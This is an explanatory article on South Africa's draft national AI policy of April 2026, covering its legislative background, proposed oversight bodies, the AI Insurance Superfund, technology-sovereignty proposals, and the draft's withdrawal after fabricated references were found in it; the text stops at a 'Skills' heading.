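# South Africa's draft national AI policy of April 2026 and its withdrawal over fabricated references

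## How South Africa came to write a national AI policy, up to March 2026

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) published an 86-page draft national policy on artificial intelligence for public comment. Sixteen days later its minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because its reference list contained works that do not exist. In a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checking. The affair drew attention because the draft was meant to guard against this kind of failure. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) remarks that the drafters had not applied the human oversight they recommended.

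A hallucination is false output that a generative AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, presents as fact. A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, even if the journal it names is real. Chatbots readily produce such references, but people can invent sources too, so a fabricated reference does not by itself prove that anyone used AI.

### The department, the minister and the Cabinet

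The DCDT is the national department in charge of telecommunications, broadcasting and digital policy. A director-general heads its officials, deputy directors-general run its branches, and the minister answers for it politically. Malatsi, who became minister in July 2024, belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), for many years the main opposition to the African National Congress (ANC). The ANC lost its parliamentary majority in the May 2024 election and formed a coalition with the DA and several smaller parties. DA politicians took over some departments under President Cyril Ramaphosa of the ANC.

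Malatsi could not make AI policy alone. Section 85 of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa (1996) vests executive authority in the President, who exercises it together with the other members of the Cabinet, including by "developing and implementing national policy". The notice publishing the draft cites this power, which is set out in subsection (2)(b). The section does not distinguish between the President's party and its partners. Malatsi's department could write the draft, but a Cabinet that included the ANC as well as his own party, the DA, had to approve it before it went out for comment.

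Section 92 of the Constitution makes Cabinet members accountable to Parliament collectively and individually. The response to the draft's failure involved both kinds of accountability. ANC members of Parliament demanded that Malatsi explain himself to the portfolio committee, the National Assembly committee that oversees the DCDT, although their party sat in the Cabinet that had let the draft through. On 5 June, almost six weeks after Malatsi announced the withdrawal, SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported that the Cabinet had separately approved it.

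Proposals pass through clusters, which the South African Government describes as groups of departments with overlapping programmes that discuss matters before they reach the Cabinet. Each cluster of ministers gets technical support from a matching cluster of directors-general. The DCDT belongs to the economic cluster and the international cooperation, trade and security cluster.

### From a framework to a law

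The Presidency's *National Policy Development Framework 2020*, which the Cabinet adopted in December 2020, is the official guide to making policy. In the process it describes, a department first writes a green paper, a draft policy for discussion. After consultation, this becomes a white paper, the government's final position. The department can then turn the white paper into a bill. If Parliament passes the bill, the resulting Act takes effect once the President has signed it and proclaimed a starting date. Ministers add the detail through regulations made under the Act.

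Departments have followed this route less and less strictly since the 1990s, and the Presidency complains of "pronounced confusion" over what separates a green paper from a white paper, a framework, a policy or a strategy. The DCDT, for example, used neither of the traditional names for its AI policy. It planned a framework, then a draft policy, 60 days of public comment, a final policy, and then regulations and perhaps an AI Act. The draft policy of 2026 corresponded roughly to a green paper, and the final policy would have corresponded roughly to a white paper. The match is loose because a green paper in the Presidency's sense goes to Parliament for debate and a vote, and the timetable that the DCDT gave MPs in February 2026 included no such vote.

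A draft policy therefore binds nobody, and neither would the finished version. The Presidency states that even a white paper has no force of law. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) says at one point that its guidelines "must be followed", but no company or official would have broken a law by ignoring them. The draft's explanatory note describes it as a work in progress and a point of departure, deliberately worded loosely so that industry and specialists could help settle the definitions.

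The withdrawal did not change anyone's legal duties. The laws that already apply to AI stayed in force. Kabelo Dlothi, a lawyer quoted in *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase* (Mawson, 2026), lists among them the statutes on personal information, consumer protection, electronic transactions, cybercrime and copyright. Fasken advised clients to keep using the 2024 framework as a guide, saying it was still "firmly in place". That is sensible advice, though the framework is no more binding than the draft was. A policy sets the direction for later regulations, which is why its evidence matters.

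In its official guidance, the Presidency wants policy to start from research, practical experience, citizens' views and evaluations of what has worked before. It warns that some departments write policy entirely in-house while others leave it all to academics or consultants, and it recommends combining the two. Since 2015, every policy, bill and regulation has had to go through the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System, in which officials set out who would gain from a proposal, who would pay and what could go wrong. The whole process should take about 12 to 21 months.

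### Six years of preparation

The AI policy took much longer than that, counting from the first work on it. The presidential commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a label for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies, reported in 2020, and both the 2024 framework and the draft policy list its report among their sources. Mlindi Mashologu, the DCDT's deputy director-general for digital society and economy, told MPs that background work on a framework also began in 2020 and that South Africa led the drafting of an AI blueprint for the African Union in 2021 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*).

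In April 2024 the DCDT issued its first public document on a national AI plan, a discussion document, and set up an advisory council of AI experts (Engineering News, *Deadline looms for comments on framework that will shape South Africa's AI policy*). Pretorius, Ongeso and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the firm Bowmans, report that some readers welcomed the document as a first step while others found it full of errors and half-finished thoughts. Critics also objected that it didn't mention the government's draft policy on data and cloud computing. These complaints about an earlier document gave the DCDT a public warning about the quality of its AI work two years before the draft policy failed.

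Pressure also came from the rest of the continent. The African Union published its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, the month Malatsi took office, and called on member states to act. DLA Piper counts Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the few African countries that had adopted national AI policies by the spring of 2026. South Africa still had none, although it had contributed to the continental strategy, according to Mzekandaba's account of the February briefing. The draft policy lists the strategy among the international frameworks it connects with.

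### The 2024 framework and its date

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) runs to 13 numbered pages and presents itself as a first step towards a policy. Its analysis uses the "Futures Triangle", a method that sorts the influences on a country's future into present pressures, attractive visions and inherited obstacles. Under the first heading come rapid technical change and the need for growth, under the second a more equal and productive economy, and under the third the digital divide, old inequalities, slow institutions and outdated regulation. Then follow twelve "strategic pillars":

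- talent and capacity
- digital infrastructure
- research and innovation
- use of AI in the public sector
- ethical guidelines
- privacy and data protection
- safety and security
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and the reduction of bias
- human control of technology
- professional responsibility
- cultural and human values

The framework gives most pillars an aim and two or three one-line measures. For infrastructure, for instance, it lists supercomputers and better connectivity, with no costs or dates. It also says a national policy would lay the basis for AI regulations and "potentially an AI Act".

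The framework's account of policymaking says that officials must critically evaluate the evidence they rely on, including academic research. Its section on human control calls for people to oversee critical AI decisions, "especially in Generative AI". The DCDT wrote down these precautions about twenty months before it published a draft with invented sources.

The framework was published with errors. Its table of contents lists only nine of the twelve pillars, and one sentence describes a future in which "poverty, unemployment and equality are overcome". The draft policy corrects this to "inequality". People make such mistakes without AI, so they don't show whether it was used, but they do suggest that nobody read the final text closely.

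Published sources give different dates for the framework's publication. The OECD's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026), an entry in an international catalogue of AI policies, gives October 2024. The law firm Michalsons says the DCDT "formally published" it on 16 October, and Engineering News gives 25 October. But TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported its publication on 14 August 2024, linked to the full document and quoted phrases that appear in the framework. Madondo gives the same day in *The National AI Policy Framework*, and both the draft policy and Mashologu's briefing to MPs give August.

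The framework dates from August, and the formal consultation on it from October. After the August news reports, Pretorius and colleagues observed that the DCDT had not put the framework on its official website and that nobody yet knew how or when it would take comments. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* is consistent with this, with adoption in August and a consultation from 25 October to 29 November. The same page also dates the adoption to April 2023, which contradicts its own timeline and must be a mistake. None of this explains the gap between 16 and 25 October. Michalsons gives 22 November as the deadline for comments, a week earlier than the other two, so the DCDT may have announced the consultation twice or extended it.

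### From 32 submissions to Cabinet approval

The DCDT received 32 submissions on the framework. In its draft, the department lists these submissions as one of the policy's three foundations, along with the framework itself and discussions within government through the cluster system. It also describes its own process as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based", and says it included universities, industry, civil society and grassroots movements. Thirty-two submissions is not many for a policy meant to cover the whole economy, though a single submission can represent many firms or people.

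Much of the draft came directly from the framework. The Futures Triangle section is repeated almost word for word, with a few additions on data quality and new industries. The framework was 13 pages long and listed 12 references, while the draft ran to 86 pages and listed 67. The fabricated references appeared in this longer list.

By October 2025, according to Mawson, Malatsi had said in an interview that the country was getting closer to a finished policy. On 24 February 2026 DCDT officials briefed the portfolio committee. Mzekandaba attributes the presentation to Mashologu, while TechCentral attributes much the same remarks to another deputy director-general, Alfred Mmoto. In both reports, the plan was for the draft to go to the economic cluster and a Cabinet committee in March, then to the full Cabinet, and then into the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, for 60 days of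 comment. The DCDT expected to finish the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which began on 1 April 2026, and to develop regulations and guidelines in 2027/28.

Several MPs thought this was too slow and asked whether the DCDT could bring the end date forward. Mashologu said the department would try, and Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, then director-general, agreed that it should review the time frames. MPs at the meeting mostly pressed for speed, but they also raised the lack of skills, the effect on jobs and the need for clear accountability. No evidence links this pressure to the fabricated references.

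By then the draft had passed its main administrative tests. Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) reports that it had its impact-assessment certificate and the agreement of all the clusters of directors-general. The law firm took this to mean that the draft had wide support across departments and was ready for public scrutiny. The approvals are better evidence of support than of readiness, because an impact assessment weighs costs, benefits and risks, and a cluster looks at whether a proposal fits with the work of other departments. A draft could pass both without anyone looking up the journal articles it cited, and the officials and ministers who handled it later had some reason to assume that the department had done so.

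The Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026. The Gazette notice describes this decision as "combined with" a special sitting on 1 April, but does not explain why it took two meetings. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, announced the result on 2 April, and SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026) makes clear that the Cabinet had agreed to publish a draft, not to adopt a policy. Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April. On the same day Omega Shelembe, as acting director-general, signed the foreword, which thanks everyone whose insights shaped the policy.

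## The draft of 10 April 2026: aims, timetable and new institutions

The draft that Malatsi signed was far more ambitious than the 2024 framework but kept its basic structure. It reuses all twelve of the framework's pillars as "building blocks" and adds two more, one on start-ups and small firms and one on international collaboration. It groups the fourteen blocks under six new pillars, in a part that takes up 39 of the 86 pages. Definitions of AI, a statement of the problem and chapters on regulation and monitoring precede this part, and a one-page conclusion and the references follow it.

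The vision fits on one line: AI for "inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies broke this down into six objectives, which match the six pillars in order:

- strengthen education, research and training in AI, through school curricula, public campaigns and community centres
- use AI in public services and industry, and support start-ups
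- establish an AI Ethics Board, a National AI Commission or Office, and an AI Regulatory Authority
- develop local ethical standards that fit international norms
- use AI to preserve indigenous languages, arts, music and literature, and to translate between the 12 official languages
- design AI tools for rural development, healthcare, public services and schooling

In February Baker McKenzie had listed only five pillars, with none for growth and job creation. Either the DCDT added that pillar in the last weeks or the law firm left it out.

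None of the objectives has a number or a date. The draft leaves those to later sector strategies, which would need measurable targets, a responsible institution and a budget. Some measures under the pillars are still fairly specific. To help start-ups, for example, the DCDT proposed accelerators like Singapore's, an AI Innovation Fund, and legal exemptions that would let the government buy directly from small firms. Other measures are little more than headings. In a list of ways AI should help distribute productive assets, one item reads "Smart Land and Resource Allocation", with no explanation of what the software would decide. Land is one of the most disputed subjects in South African politics, and the same pillar includes a rule that AI should not replace human decisions in critical government functions.

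The priority sectors are education, healthcare and agriculture, with public administration as a "key lever or tool". These priorities have little effect on the rest of the document. The explanatory note provides for working groups on manufacturing, energy, infrastructure, transport and trade. The planned pilot projects cover healthcare, education, urban planning and national security, but not agriculture.

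### Risk levels and regulatory options

Malatsi called the approach to regulation risk-based, with stronger oversight where AI poses higher risks to people, rights and markets, according to The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework*. The drafters took the idea partly from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI, sets strict conditions for others and leaves most alone.

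The draft's examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring, law enforcement, healthcare and the control of water and energy supplies. An organisation using AI for these purposes would have to provide understandable explanations and name an official or entity responsible for the system. It would have to tell people in plain language when an automated decision affects them, and they could challenge the result. It would also face audits, bias tests and periodic certification by an independent body.

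The timetable refers to four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, medium and low), but the draft doesn't define them or specify who would assign systems to them. It also doesn't list any uses that South Africa would ban outright, although a line about stopping AI from exploiting children's behaviour for commercial gain comes close. One passage makes gender and human rights impact assessments mandatory for "all AI systems, particularly in high-risk domains", which, taken literally, would apply at every level of risk and include systems such as spam filters.

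The explanatory note had warned readers that the wording was loose on purpose. On regulation the DCDT went further and set out four approaches without choosing between them:

- An ethics-first approach would impose strict safeguards, such as an ethics checklist at every stage of development, at the risk of slowing innovation.
- Flexible regulation would let firms test products in "sandboxes", meaning trials under a regulator's supervision, but might miss dangers or produce uneven standards.
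- An economic strategy would put growth and productivity first and could widen inequality.
- Alignment with global standards would help trade and credibility but leave less room for local needs.

The drafters ideally wanted a combination of approaches that varied with each sector's needs. That is reasonable in principle, since a hospital and a music app don't need the same rules. But they didn't match any sector to any approach, so a bank or a clinic could not tell from the draft whether to expect a checklist or a sandbox.

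Later pages add more possibilities, several labelled "OPTION". They include broad principles instead of detailed rules, "guardrails" that mark out where change is allowed, a "Just AI" approach aimed at reducing inequality, licences for high-risk systems, and legislation in some sectors. The draft also leaves open whether AI professionals need their own accrediting body. It commits more firmly to human oversight, requiring people to oversee critical AI decisions and critical systems to have "safety brakes", but it does not define "critical". It also does not settle how far South Africa should rely on foreign computing.

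### A first year that had already ended

The explanatory note contains a three-year timetable based on the government's financial years.

| Year | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 1 (2025/26) | Finalise the policy; publish draft requirements for unacceptable risks; start work on guidelines |
| 2 (2026/27) | Publish the guidelines; put requirements for high-risk uses into effect; publish draft requirements for medium and low risks; adopt sector strategies; begin designing the institutions and secure funding for them |
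| 3 (2027/28) | Carry out everything still outstanding |

Under the DCDT's schedule, the final policy was due by the end of Year 1, on 31 March 2026, but the first draft appeared ten days after that. The draft's title page is dated March 2026, but even if it had been published at the start of that month, a 60-day comment period would have run past the deadline.

In February the DCDT had already given MPs the more realistic date of 2026/27, so the note probably contains an older schedule that nobody updated. TechCentral missed the mistake and called 2025/26 the current financial year in its report on the draft. Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026) placed the process early in Year 2, with a final policy expected by the end of that year.

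The delay would also have disrupted the order of the later steps. If the DCDT finished the policy only at the end of Year 2, it would have had to publish guidelines and enforce high-risk requirements under a policy that was still a draft. Design of the new institutions was also due to start only in Year 2, so existing regulators would have had to enforce the first rules. The timetable covered all remaining work in a single line for Year 3. The DCDT also planned to review the policy every three years, or sooner if technology or the law changed significantly.

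### The proposed bodies

TechCentral counted seven new oversight bodies in the draft. Going by its description, one of them, the Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre, would use AI to monitor how efficiently services run across government and society, rather than oversee AI itself. The table below summarises the other six, staying close to the draft's wording.

| Body | Task and powers | Place in government and funding | Relation to existing regulators |
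|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and its implementation, bring interested parties together, monitor progress | "Standalone"; either a public entity or a more independent non-profit company with partial public funding; could house some of the other bodies | No detail |
| AI Ethics Board | "Enforce ethical governance" on bias, privacy and fairness, with input from companies' own ethics boards | Possibly a non-profit company, with the same two choices as the Commission | No detail |
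| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems, issue certificates, conduct gender and human rights impact assessments | No detail | A "harmonized" environment with existing authorities |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Allow people to challenge AI-driven decisions and obtain redress | No detail | No detail |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety, write and distribute guidelines | No detail | Works with similar bodies abroad; no detail on South African ones |
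| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people or entities for harm from AI where liability is hard to determine | No detail | No detail |

The entry on the Commission's legal status seems to be a copying error. It uses the same words as the entry for the Ethics Board, making the choice between a public entity and an independent company depend on the relationship between "the Board" and the DCDT. The entry does not mention the Commission having a board.

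The draft doesn't give any of these bodies an explicit power to fine a company or order it to switch off a system, even though the Ethics Board's main task is enforcement. The Board might be a non-profit company, but a regulator needs powers from an Act of Parliament to compel a private firm to open its software to auditors. The DCDT raised legislation only as a possibility for some sectors and proposed no bill to set up the new bodies. TechCentral pointed out that the DCDT also gave no budget figures for them.

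Their tasks overlap in several places, most clearly on bias. The Ethics Board would deal with it, the Regulatory Authority would audit systems for fairness, and the existing South African Human Rights Commission would "address biases in AI systems". The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, would police discrimination in its own sector. The draft assigns certification to the Regulatory Authority but, almost forty pages later, calls for an "independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes systems. This may be the same organisation. In another passage, the draft calls the Regulatory Authority the "AI Regulatory Council", again without explanation.

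Coordination is just as crowded. The DCDT would lead the policy and oversee compliance, while the Commission would coordinate its implementation. A National AI Regulatory Forum, run by the DCDT, would coordinate the regulators. Its listed members are:

- ICASA
- the Information Regulator, which enforces data protection law
- the Competition Commission
- the Reserve Bank
- the Financial Sector Conduct Authority
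- the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
- the trade department

The new Regulatory Authority is not on the list, and neither is the Human Rights Commission.

The draft is much clearer about the existing regulators. ICASA would be responsible for AI in networks and broadcasting, the Information Regulator for privacy, the Competition Commission for fairness in digital markets, and the financial regulators for AI in financial technology. The draft describes ICASA's role in more detail than that of any other regulator, old or new. ICASA would require algorithmic impact assessments from licensees that use high-risk systems, run sandboxes and learn to audit algorithms.

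This division of labour fits Baker McKenzie's report in February that the government had chosen to work through several existing regulators instead of a single one for AI. The published draft keeps that model but adds an AI regulator. Bowmans' *Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy published for public comment* (2026) fairly summarises the text by listing the new and old bodies side by side. An AI authority could work alongside specialist regulators if it had a narrow job, such as certifying systems that no other regulator covers. Under the draft's broad wording, a bank's credit model could fall to the Regulatory Authority, the Ethics Board, the Information Regulator and the financial regulators at once, with no rule for which acts first.

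### The AI Insurance Superfund

The Citizen called the Superfund the centrepiece of the policy. The draft describes it in two sentences, repeats them almost word for word elsewhere, and mentions it briefly two more times. The fund would compensate "individuals or entities harmed by AI-driven outcomes" and act as a safety net where liability is difficult to determine, especially for systems in "ambiguous decision-making spaces", a phrase the draft doesn't explain.

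The draft doesn't even settle who could claim from the fund. One passage refers to "entities", which would include companies, but another refers only to "affected individuals". The draft doesn't limit the kind of harm, so in principle the fund could cover a wrong diagnosis, a lost job, a damaged reputation or a crash involving a self-driving car. One of the two full descriptions of the fund comes directly under a point about deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI), which suggests the drafters were thinking of damaged reputations as well as injuries.

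The draft does not specify who would pay. The word "insurance" implies premiums, perhaps from companies that build or use AI, but the draft mentions neither premiums nor a levy. Taxpayers might have to fund it instead.

The argument for such a fund is stronger than the description of it. Donrich Thaldar and Siddharthiya Pillay, legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, set out the problem in comments on healthcare reported by Khanyile (2026), in *Draft AI Policy*. An injured person normally has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which can be almost impossible when nobody can trace how a system reached its answer. Product liability law is designed for products that stay the same after sale, but some AI systems keep learning. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it did nothing wrong, which could burden firms that had no fair chance to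 prevent the harm. A common fund would avoid leaving the victim with nothing while lawyers argue about these questions.

### How far the Road Accident Fund comparison holds

The Road Accident Fund is a South African state body that compensates victims of road accidents. The *Road Accident Fund Act* (1996) finances it through a fuel levy and loans. The fund covers losses from bodily injury or death, such as medical costs, lost income and a family's loss of support. It pays for pain and other non-financial harm only if the injury is serious. Claimants must submit a prescribed form and a medical report, generally within three years if the driver or owner has been identified. In exchange, victims lose the right to sue the driver or owner, unless the fund cannot pay.

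Both schemes are based on the idea that a victim should be able to claim from a common pool without first finding a wrongdoer who has money. The existing fund also covers some hit-and-run cases, where nobody knows who was driving. This looks similar to an AI case where nobody can tell whether the developer, the data supplier or the user caused the harm.

Unlike the Road Accident Fund, the Superfund is meant for cases in which liability is hard to establish. The Road Accident Fund pays only when a driver, a vehicle owner or the owner's employee caused the harm through negligence or another wrongful act. Even after a hit-and-run, the victim must show that the unknown driver did something wrong. If neither the driver nor the owner would have been liable under ordinary law, the Road Accident Fund owes nothing. A Superfund with the same rules would tend to exclude the cases it was supposed to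 cover.

AI harms such as a refused loan, a rejected job application or a deepfake also usually cause no bodily injury, so most wouldn't qualify under the Act. Funding would be difficult too, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a fuel levy, which collects more from people who drive more and so roughly matches the risk they create. The government could charge developers, companies that use AI or providers of computing power, but each choice would put the cost on different people, and foreign developers might be hard to charge. The drafters also didn't decide whether victims could still sue. If they couldn't, companies would have less reason to be careful, unless the fund could recover its money from them. The Road Accident Fund can recover money from drivers only in limited cases, such as drunk or unlicensed driving.

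"Modelled after" may mean only that the state would run a compensation fund. But the government had been trying to abandon the Road Accident Fund's model for years. The Minister of Transport (2014) published a bill to replace the fund with a scheme that would pay fixed benefits regardless of fault. That scheme would have suited AI better than the existing fund does, because claimants would not have to prove negligence.

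Twelve years later the old system was still in place and in trouble. *RAF inquiry* (Cokayne, 2026) reported in July that Parliament's public accounts committee wanted a full rethink of the Road Accident Fund. *Crash victims, families left destitute as RAF drags feet on payments* (Dube, 2026) reported that the fund had a payment backlog of about R20 billion in September. *Liquidity Challenges Facing the Road Accident Fund Concern the Portfolio Committee* (2026), a parliamentary statement on allAfrica, reports that the transport minister, Barbara Creecy, wants a no-fault system because disputes over blame lead to costly litigation. She also wants the fund to rely less on the fuel levy as electric cars spread.

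The drafters could not have read these reports, which came out after the AI draft, but the fund's difficulties were not new. The Citizen was already calling the fund "embattled" in its article on the draft. *As little as 6% of RAF spend goes to medical care* (Child, 2026) reports that 53% of the fund's spending goes to loss-of-income claims. Most of the spending therefore depends on estimates of what people have lost or would have earned, and AI claims about refused loans or jobs would depend on similar estimates.

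### A refused loan, step by step

The Citizen used an unfairly refused loan as an example of what the policy was meant to address. Suppose a shopkeeper with a good repayment record is refused a bank loan to buy stock because a scoring model gives low scores to people from her township. The bank blames the foreign company that supplied the model, and the supplier blames the data. Under the draft, she would pursue her claim roughly as follows.

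1. She learns that software made the decision. The bank would have to notify her in plain language. The draft sets no deadline for this and no penalty if the bank keeps quiet.

2. She asks for the reason. Credit scoring is one of the draft's own examples of a high-risk use, so the explanation would have to be "sufficient". The drafters didn't settle whether that means a list of the main factors, access to her data or an account of how the model works.

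3. She contests the refusal. The Ombudsperson would be the natural place to go, but the draft doesn't specify whether she must complain to the bank first or whether the office could order the bank to reconsider. She might also have a case before the Information Regulator under section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act, which restricts important decisions based only on automated profiling. The DCDT wanted to apply that section to AI but didn't explain how the two offices would share a complaint.

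4. Somebody establishes that the refusal was wrong. The Regulatory Authority could audit the model for bias. Banks also turn down reliable customers without any help from AI, however, and the draft contains no test for telling a wrongful refusal from an ordinary business decision. Foreign suppliers would have to meet local accountability standards, but nothing in the text would force this one to open its model to the auditors.

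5. She shows that liability is difficult to determine. Two parts of the draft pull against each other here. Organisations must take responsibility for the results of their AI systems, and a named official or entity must answer for them. If that makes the bank liable, the case is clear and falls outside the Superfund. If a dispute between the bank and its supplier is enough to make liability unclear, the bank has a reason to start one. The drafters didn't say who would decide.

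6. She proves her loss. She may have missed the profit on stock that she couldn't buy, or paid more interest to another lender. The Road Accident Fund would reject the claim because nobody was hurt. The Superfund might accept it, but the draft has no rules on what counts as a loss or how to calculate it.

7. The fund pays. Every detail of this step is open: the maximum amount, the time limit for claiming, the right to appeal, and whether the fund could recover the money from the bank or its supplier.

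To fill part of the gap, Thaldar and Pillay proposed a special dispute-resolution body that would run the fund, settle cases through reconciliation instead of litigation, and turn what it learned into guidelines. It could take over the decisions in the last three steps. As Khanyile reports it, their proposal leaves open where the fund's money would come from.

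## What the draft said about dependence on foreign technology

The draft contains two opposing positions on foreign technology. In its proposals on digital infrastructure, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies recommends working with "international cloud providers and regional supercomputing hubs" and using computing capacity abroad, partly to spare the local electricity supply. An indented point directly below presents "a contrary view" that relying on foreign infrastructure puts sensitive South African data at risk, so the country must invest in its own. That point ends with an instruction to make plans to reduce "current hardware dependence on the US and China", given the rivalry between them.

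The layout suggests that this instruction belongs to the contrary view, but it is worded as a command like the others in the list, which suggests that the DCDT meant to carry it out. The introduction to the same proposals is a little clearer, because there the DCDT argues in its own voice that "investment in domestic infrastructure is also needed, to ensure data sovereignty". It evidently wanted some local capacity alongside foreign services, though it didn't say how much of each.

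Press coverage made the draft's position sound firmer than it was. On 15 April, TechCentral quoted the passage without the words "A contrary view is that", under a headline saying South Africa was "too dependent" on the two powers. The draft does not use the phrase "too dependent", and it mentions China only in this passage.

Even so, the passage improved on the 2024 framework. Tech Policy Press' *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* had criticised that document for overlooking how much control firms in the US, Europe and China have over hardware and infrastructure. The 2026 draft addressed the point in one sentence, which did not mention Europe.

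The draft often used the word "sovereignty", as in "data sovereignty", "AI sovereignty" and "South African sovereignty in technology", but never defined it. Technological sovereignty usually means a country's ability to control the data, computing and software on which it depends. Data sovereignty is narrower and means that a country's own laws govern its data, including who may see them. A hospital could keep its records in Johannesburg under South African law and still process them on American machines with Chinese software.

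*Sovereignty AI* (Maetsa, 2026) lists energy, chips, computing power, data centres, foundation models and data among the layers of technology that a large AI system depends on. The DCDT's draft had proposals for most of these layers and for skills, but these vary greatly in substance.

### Chips

The DCDT offered least on chips, the layer over which South Africa has least control. The draft did not propose a domestic chip industry. Apart from the promise to make plans, it listed "local manufacturing" among its aims for the public sector and called for a secure long-term supply of critical minerals and rare earths. It also suggested subsidised computing time for start-ups, which it called "compute credits". These would make imported chips cheaper to use, but the chips would still come from abroad.

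South Africa has minerals to bargain with. It mines roughly 70% of the world's platinum and about 38% of its manganese, according to US Geological Survey figures that TechCentral cited in August. The draft treated minerals only as a resource the country would need, and didn't discuss trading access to them for access to chips.

### Data centres and cloud

The draft proposed several overlapping sources of computing power. It called for a network of national data centres, shared supercomputing sites called "AI giga-factories" for start-ups and researchers, and decentralised "Regional AI Factories" to give regions control of their data. It also proposed building a federated cloud with other African countries, in which each country would keep its own facilities but share capacity. It gave no size for any of these and didn't explain how a giga-factory would differ from a regional factory.

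Tredger (2026) reports in *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty* that Mondli Gungubele, the deputy communications minister, said in November that South Africa already had more than 50 data centres, with tens of billions of rands in further investment planned. President Ramaphosa has said in a speech published by the Presidency that the country has about 70% of Africa's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies use.

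Much of the cloud business is American. Daily News' *Malatsi addresses Starlink concerns, insists the country's data must be protected* (2025) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as key contributors to the growth of the cloud market, which Malatsi expected to exceed R130 billion in 2028. SAnews' *South Africa is building a secure and inclusive digital future* later reported that Google plans four hubs to make cloud services in Africa more reliable and will put the first, a "Digital Exchange Port", in the Eastern Cape.

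The main Chinese supplier in this debate is Huawei. The South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026) reports that the science department signed a letter of intent with the company in 2025 for a "comprehensive partnership" to deploy and localise advanced technology. The science department had therefore already agreed to work more closely with Huawei when the DCDT wrote about reducing dependence on Chinese hardware. The draft's reference list includes Huawei and Microsoft among the organisations that commented on the 2024 framework.

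The draft said little about public computing capacity. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, hosts the Centre for High Performance Computing, which CSIR's *African AI must drive G20 agenda* describes as part of the National Integrated Cyberinfrastructure System. The drafters listed the 2014 framework for that system among relevant laws and policies but never mentioned the centre. They wanted to raise the country's "national computing power index" but didn't give its current value, how much public capacity already existed or how much researchers needed.

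The draft's energy proposals are also in tension. The drafters proposed computing abroad to relieve the strain on local infrastructure, but on the next page they promised data centres in South Africa "favourable terms" in the national energy mix. A government could do both, for instance by sending only the heaviest work abroad, but the draft has no rule for deciding which work goes where.

### Foundation models

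The DCDT wanted developers to use open-source tools widely and the state to support research into language models for underserved African languages. It didn't propose building a national foundation model, which is a large general-purpose AI model that other developers adapt to their own needs. It left rules for the most capable models to "further policy development", because some of them pose unpredictable risks and would need different regulatory thresholds.

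The draft also said the policy should be technology-neutral and not prescribe "specific technologies or service providers". Such a rule normally protects competition, but it is hard to reconcile with reducing reliance on two particular countries, since the state can hardly do that without steering some purchases to other suppliers.

Tech Policy Press' *South Africa Has AI Leverage Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* sets out a choice that the drafters didn't make, between three ways of getting access to models:

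- Huawei could host models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This would be cheap, but the data might be accessible under Chinese law.
- Users could rely on closed American models. These are more capable and, in the article's view, safer for data, but users reach them only through the developer's own service.
- South African organisations could run open-weight models on local infrastructure that meets minimum terms, under South African data rules.

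The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer cannot switch that copy off, and the data can stay in the country. This option comes closest to what the DCDT seemed to want, and it would not require training a large model from scratch. The model would still run on imported chips, and South Africa would depend on foreign developers to keep publishing better versions.

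The article somewhat understates the risk of the American option. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order a US company to hand over data it stores in another country, so keeping the servers in Johannesburg wouldn't prevent such an order.

### Data

The DCDT made its most detailed proposals on data. It wanted "significant investments" in collecting local data, a sustained effort to prepare large and varied datasets for AI, and easier developer access to material held by public broadcasters. Recordings in South Africa's less widely used languages are valuable because developers have much less training text and speech in languages such as isiNdebele than in English.

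Malatsi had made a similar case in August 2025, when he called on South Africans to "build AI that speaks our languages". In the same speech, he praised Google for its work on African languages (TechAfrica News, 2025). The draft doesn't reserve the new datasets for local developers, so Google could presumably use them too. That might produce better translation tools sooner, but it wouldn't make South Africa less dependent on Google.

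The drafters wanted to prevent "colonial-era data extraction practices", in which foreign companies take valuable data and return little to the people who produced it. They proposed clear protocols for sending data abroad in finance, online trade, logistics and healthcare, based on the existing National Policy on Data and Cloud. They called data sovereignty in public procurement "essential", but didn't list any data that must stay in South Africa or explain what a department should do if the best bid came from a foreign cloud company.

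The drafters contradicted themselves in one passage on data. They called for treating data as a public good when the data are neither private nor regulated, which would encourage sharing. In the next sentence, they also called "local personal data" a public good, because such data provide "market intelligence". But the Protection of Personal Information Act regulates personal data, and elsewhere the drafters demanded strict enforcement of that Act. They may have meant that the public should share in the profits from personal data, but they didn't explain this.

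### Skills

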